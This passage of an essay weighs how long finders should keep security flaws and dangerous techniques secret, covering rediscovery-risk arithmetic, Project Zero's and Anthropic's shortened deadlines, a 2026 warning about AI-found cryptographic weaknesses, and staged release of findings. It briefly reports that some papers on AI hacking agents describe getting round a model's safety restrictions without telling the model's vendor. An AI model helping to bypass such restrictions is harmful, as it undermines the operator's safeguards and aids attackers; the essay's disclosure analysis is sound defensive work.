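Suppose each extra day of a vendor's work will spare users 10 units of harm after disclosure, and users would suffer an extra 1,000 units if attackers found the flaw during the embargo. At 5.7 per cent a year, RAND's median for one group's exploits, the daily chance of rediscovery is about 0.016 per cent. Another day of secrecy therefore adds 0.16 units of harm on average and prevents 10. If rediscovery takes six months on average, the daily chance is about 0.55 per cent and the added harm is 5.5 units, so the finder should still wait. Near the end of the work, another day might prevent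 only 1 unit. The finder should then keep waiting at RAND's rate but publish at the six-month rate.

A half-written patch usually protects nobody, so the finder has to compare the risk of rediscovery over the whole remaining wait with the benefit of the finished patch. Suppose the patch will save 500 units. If it needs 20 more days, the expected loss from rediscovery is about 100 units at the faster rate, and waiting is clearly better. If it needs 200 days, the expected loss is about 670 units, and waiting is no longer worth it.

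The embargo should also end early if attackers start using the flaw, because silence then mainly keeps users from protecting themselves. Anthropic allows vendors only seven days in that case.

### Why disclosure deadlines are getting shorter

An organisation that reports many flaws can't make this calculation for each one, so it sets a standard deadline and announces it in advance. Project Zero and Anthropic both used 90 days. The table shows how the risk grows with the length of the embargo, first at RAND's rate of rediscovery and then at a rate where rediscovery takes six months on average.

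| Length of embargo | Chance of rediscovery at 5.7% a year | Chance if rediscovery takes six months on average | Average time attackers hold the flaw in secret, at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 15% | 2.3 days |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 22% | 5.1 days |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 28% | 8.9 days |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 39% | 19 days |

The last column is an average over all flaws, including those that nobody rediscovers. At RAND's rate, the average for a 90-day embargo is less than one day. At the faster rate, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 reduces average secret use by about seven-eighths, because attackers are less likely to find the flaw in time and have fewer days to use it if they do. Six months is only an example, since neither organisation has published a rediscovery rate, but it shows why a deadline that seemed cautious in 2017 can now look too risky.

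Since 2021, Project Zero had given vendors up to 90 days to write a fix, plus 30 days for users to install it. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich announced that the team would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, with no extra time for installation. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

The team will also publish on schedule whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. It used to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a fix was complete, but it now finds too many flaws to do that for each one. It still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are already using or that someone else has published, and it will publish early if the vendor asks.

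Vendors objected that an immediate cut to the deadline would give attackers details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. The table supports them if they really can't work faster. If a vendor needs 60 days whatever the deadline, publishing on day 30 would expose its users to every attacker for 30 days. Keeping quiet for all 60 days would expose them for about nine days on average, and only to attackers who had found the flaw themselves. A shorter deadline therefore helps only if it makes vendors faster, which is why Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps.

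Vendors also worried that they might have to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious flaws that other people had reported with no deadline, and that a vendor that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. The gradual schedule gives vendors time to improve, but it does little to stop less serious flaws from being fixed first. That problem will probably get worse as the deadline shortens, unless other finders shorten their deadlines too.

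Three days later, Anthropic announced a larger cut. From 1 January 2027, it will give vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. If a program's maintainers don't reply, it will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will try to include a patch or another remedy with each report, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports at once.

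The two organisations disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero applies one deadline to everything it reports, because a flaw's severity doesn't make attackers more or less likely to find it. The embargo rule mostly supports this, because greater harm raises the value of preparation and the damage from rediscovery equally. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws still makes sense, because it helps a vendor with more reports than it can handle at once decide what to fix first.

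Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether to delay publishing full technical details after a patch. Anthropic will wait 30 days, down from 45, while Project Zero considers such a wait pointless because attackers can study the patch.

Both organisations allow for flaws that nobody can fix in a month. Project Zero has occasionally extended its deadline, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as programs that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a specification, the shared document that many companies follow to build compatible products. Such flaws are somewhat like reusable techniques, because they stay useful to attackers for longer.

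### When no patch is coming

No one can patch a training method, so defenders may be no better prepared when a fixed publication date arrives than when it was set. This happened to some extent with GPT-2.

An embargo on a technique should end at a defensive milestone, a change after which attackers would gain much less from the technique. For a method of imitating voices, the milestone might be that the ten largest banks call customers back before making large payments. It should be something that people are working towards and that the finder can check. "Banks are aware of the problem" would be a poor milestone because a bank can be aware of the problem and change nothing.

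The milestone may never arrive, so the finder also needs a review date. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that researchers who withhold something always set a date or condition for reconsidering. If they let it pass without reconsidering, anyone could challenge them, and the case would go to a new committee in which at least half the members had no part in the original decision.

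The rediscovery estimate helps to set the review date. If rediscovery takes two years on average, there is a 22 per cent chance that someone will rediscover the finding within six months, so a review after six months seems reasonable. If it takes six months on average, that chance rises to 63 per cent, and the review should come within weeks.

A review should cover whether defenders have made progress and whether anyone else has found the technique. If defenders are close to the milestone, a short extension makes sense. If nobody has started work, the finder can try telling more people who could act. If no defence is possible, waiting can still delay harm, but the finder should stop describing the delay as preparation and consider whether the other benefits of publication justify the harm.

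### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in 2026, when their unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The companies had been talking privately to the US government since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

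VandeHei found it unclear whether every company agreed. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two unnamed sources told Reuters all three had paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). The sources said Google's research had been almost at a standstill since November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft,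 urged everyone else to move as soon as possible.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards NIST has approved. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not disclosing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping customers develop new attacks. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. They did not mention a pause in research.

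The findings are closer to the SHA-1 attack than to an ordinary bug. They concern mathematics that many products share and no vendor can patch, so the remedy is to replace it. As with SHA-1, a replacement already exists, which makes a warning unusually useful because operators can start switching without knowing how the attack works.

Anthropic took a quite different approach to its research on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum methods, which it published on 30 November. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it had first shown the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Attackers could not use the published attack because it would need a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists, but cryptographers could check the work and take it into account in new designs.

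### What outsiders learned from the warning

The government did not name the affected methods, and people soon began to guess which ones they were. The NSA had published guidance listing several methods that operators should find and remove. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance did not describe these methods as broken, and that none of them is currently approved for US national security systems.

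*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses about the secret. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that it might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the secret affected both elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, one of the most common curves, was "broken", although he noted that cryptographers use the word more loosely than most people do.

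If the guesses are right, the warning showed attackers where to look. They also learned that there was something to find, as Google's rivals did when the company announced its secret quantum circuits. Without the warning, however, operators would have kept planning to replace their cryptography over many years, without knowing that they might need to hurry.

The vagueness also harmed defenders. Geo News reports that the warning contributed to a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and break important systems. An operator who can't replace everything at once needs to know what to replace first. In its guidance, the NSA helped somewhat by suggesting larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a temporary measure.

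Soghoian also objects to leaving such decisions to intelligence agencies, because an agency that breaks other countries' codes may want a weakness to stay secret. He has no evidence that the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, and acknowledges that only people with access to classified information could say whether it did. But the possible conflict of interest is a good reason to include someone in the decision whose main job is to protect the public.

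The companies have not announced when they will publish their methods. Waiting for everyone to switch is probably unrealistic, because an executive order from June 2026 gives US government agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. If another party would take an average of one year to find the weaknesses, the secret would have a 57 per cent chance of lasting until the end of June 2027, but less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting until the end of 2030.

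One year is a guess, but two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, which suggests that others could too. The companies haven't said whether they found the same weakness. Waiting until the main browsers, banks and cloud services have switched would be a better milestone than waiting for complete replacement. The date could be reviewed in mid-2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems.

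### Messages that attackers have already recorded

Replacing the cryptography protects only messages sent afterwards. When a browser connects to a website, the two often use elliptic-curve cryptography to agree on a secret key, then use that key to encrypt everything they exchange. An eavesdropper can store the encrypted messages without being able to read them. If the eavesdropper later learns how to break the elliptic-curve step, they can work out the key and read the stored messages, even if the website has since switched to a better method.

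The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A company that switches in June 2027 and needs its messages to stay private for ten years could therefore suffer harm until June 2037. Each day before the switch adds to what an eavesdropper can store, so there is reason to hurry even if nobody can read the messages yet.

Digital signatures are different because a forged signature is useful only while somebody will accept it, so a bank can protect itself by refusing signatures made with the old method. The June order partly reflects this difference by giving important systems until 2030 to change how they agree on keys and until 2031 to change how they sign.

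The method can still do harm after the milestone is reached. Even if every website had switched, publication would help anyone who had stored old messages and could not yet read them. Intelligence services probably hold the largest stores, and the strongest services may find the method on their own. Publication would matter more to weaker services, or to criminals who had stolen an encrypted archive.

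The harm still declines, because most messages become less sensitive with age. A password from 2024 is worthless once its owner has changed it, but a patient's diagnosis or an informant's name may be dangerous for decades. A finder could therefore publish a general description after the switch and hold back the working code for some years longer. That would help little if others could easily write the code from the description.

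### Delaying publication without delaying research

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that when a discovery threatens systems in use, people need time to assess it and prepare. But she thinks cryptography became strong because researchers spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

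A laboratory that finds a weakness can still warn people while keeping the method secret, but if it stops looking, attackers may find the weakness first, before anyone has been warned. Anthropic and OpenAI give the same reason for testing their models before release, in a statement that cites Goldwasser.

A pause also uses up the time that a leading laboratory has to prepare defenders. One of the sources told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the lead.

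The best argument for pausing research is that spies can't steal a discovery that nobody has made. A laboratory with poor security might do more harm by finding a weakness than by leaving it undiscovered. This would justify a short pause while the laboratory restricts access and improves its security, but the argument gets weaker as rivals catch up.

The NSA has considered going further, according to Geo News, with proposals that include requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and giving the agency a first look at important findings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of the sources added that some cryptographers from other countries might lose access to their own results, which would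 leave the agency with fewer experts to help with the defence.

### Choosing how much to release

A finder does not have to publish everything at once. The choices range from a brief warning to a trained model that people can download. The table shows who can use each one.

| What the finder releases | Attackers who can use it | Defenders who can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | Skilled teams, who learn roughly where to look | People who already have a replacement or a safer procedure | The NSA's notice of 2 December |
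| The result, such as how well an attack works and what it costs | Skilled teams, who learn that a solution exists and how good it is | People deciding how soon to act | Google's figures for its quantum circuits |
| The method | Teams that can turn an idea into a program | Researchers who design and test defences | The LoRA paper |
| Working code | Less skilled people who can run and adapt a program | People who want to test their own systems | Grover's published code |
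| Model weights (a trained model's parameters) | Anyone with a powerful enough computer | People who could not afford to train the model | GPT-2 |

The finder should first release only what defenders need to act, because the finder can add to a release later but cannot take it back. In the cryptography case a warning was enough to start the replacement. A company building a detector for faked voices needs much more, perhaps including thousands of samples from the program it wants to detect.

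Releasing very little makes a claim hard to check. Defenders may ignore a warning that comes without evidence, and people can use a false warning to cause panic. Google tried to solve this with a zero-knowledge proof. A simpler solution is to show the method to a few outside experts and let them confirm the result publicly. The experts don't all have to work for the finder's own government, but each additional expert makes a leak slightly more likely.

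Navaie suggests four levels of access. Researchers can publish everything, publish with dangerous details removed, share the material only with approved people, or announce it now and release it later. They can choose a different level for each part of the work. For example, researchers who develop a voice-imitation method could publish their warning, share samples with companies that build detectors, and withhold the code until banks have changed their procedures.

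Model weights need the most caution because nobody can recall the copies once they are released. If a company instead keeps the model on its own servers, defenders can still get many of the same benefits, and the company can refuse suspicious requests or block a customer. However, users find ways around these restrictions.

Researchers often release working code without saying much about the risk. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, later revised to cover work up to 2026) reviews 54 papers that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Of these papers, 39 per cent released the code and another 11 per cent printed the instructions given to the model. Only 7 per cent said that they had withheld the code or limited access for security reasons, and 43 per cent did not say whether the code was available.

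Of the papers that released code or instructions, 70 per cent mentioned possible misuse, compared with 44 per cent of the others. They were also more likely to offer defenders at least some advice, so secrecy was not a reliable sign of caution. Of the 54 papers, 17 per cent described getting round a model's safety restrictions, but none mentioned reporting this to the company that ran the model. The company might have been able to block the method, so a short embargo would have suited that part of the work.

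### Safety and commercial secrecy

Companies also withhold research to stay ahead of competitors. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The researchers described a stricter review process and said its main purpose was to protect the company's competitive position.

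The six-month embargo was commercial, but as a side effect it might keep a dangerous method from some attackers for a useful time, since the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by roughly six months. A person close to the company told the newspaper that papers on security flaws went through a separate disclosure process, which gives the affected companies a chance to fix the flaws first.

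What a company does during the delay is better evidence of its motive than the reason it gives. A company that is worried about misuse should be telling defenders, paying for work on a defence or testing how dangerous the method is. If it tells nobody outside and publishes once a competitor has caught up, it was probably protecting its lead. Which papers it delays is also evidence, because a cheaper way to train models may be commercially valuable without being especially dangerous, and a method for disguising malicious code may be the reverse.

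A company can have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold a new training method, which might help competitors and criminals alike. It is entitled to keep trade secrets, but it should record the two reasons separately because they expire at different times. The commercial reason ends when competitors have the method, but the safety reason may last until defenders are ready. Navaie also warns that if nobody checks claims of danger, researchers can use them to hide whatever they like.

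### Writing the decision down

A written record makes it easier to notice when the reasons for secrecy no longer apply. Navaie would require five entries: who might misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, what could reduce it, how much to release, and when to reconsider. The lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would sign the record. They would also publish a short notice with their names, the general kind of material withheld and the review date.

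A public notice helps hold people to account, but like Google's announcement, it can draw other researchers to the problem. For an unusual technique, the finder could keep the notice vague or give it only to an outside body until the embargo ends.

Researchers rarely document how they weighed the decision. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, only four, or 7 per cent, explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision. Another 20 mentioned both harms and benefits without doing so. Some researchers may have considered the question carefully but not written about it. Most of the papers also came out before the leading security conferences introduced their 2026 ethics rules. At least one of those conferences, USENIX Security, now expects authors to weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead.

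Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will be enough, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it. They found that 57 per cent of the papers acknowledged possible misuse, but only 15 per cent reported a concrete measure against it. A decision record should therefore name an action that defenders will take and someone who will check whether they took it.

The record can be short. The examples below use invented estimates for a flaw in the clinics' booking program and for a new method of imitating voices.

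| Entry | Booking-program flaw | Voice-imitation method |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Single flaw that one vendor can patch | Reusable technique with no patch |
| How long it stays harmful | Clinics patch half their servers in 43 to 87 days | About five years, while companies change how they approve payments |
| How long it would stay secret | Six months on average | Two years on average |
| Who hears about it now | The vendor | The ten largest banks and a few companies that build detectors |
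| What the public gets now | Nothing | A warning not to accept a voice as proof of identity |
| Milestone | The vendor releases a tested patch | All ten banks call back before making large payments |
| Date | Publish after 30 days at the latest | Review after six months |
| Reason to act sooner | Someone attacks a clinic through the flaw | Criminals use the method or another team publishes it |

The finder should also write down what will happen if the date arrives before the milestone. For the booking program, the details come out on day 30 unless the vendor can show that a tested patch is a few days away. For the voice method, the researchers might extend the embargo once if at least five banks have changed their procedures. If none has, they could publicly name the banks, which would put some pressure on them without telling criminals how the method works.
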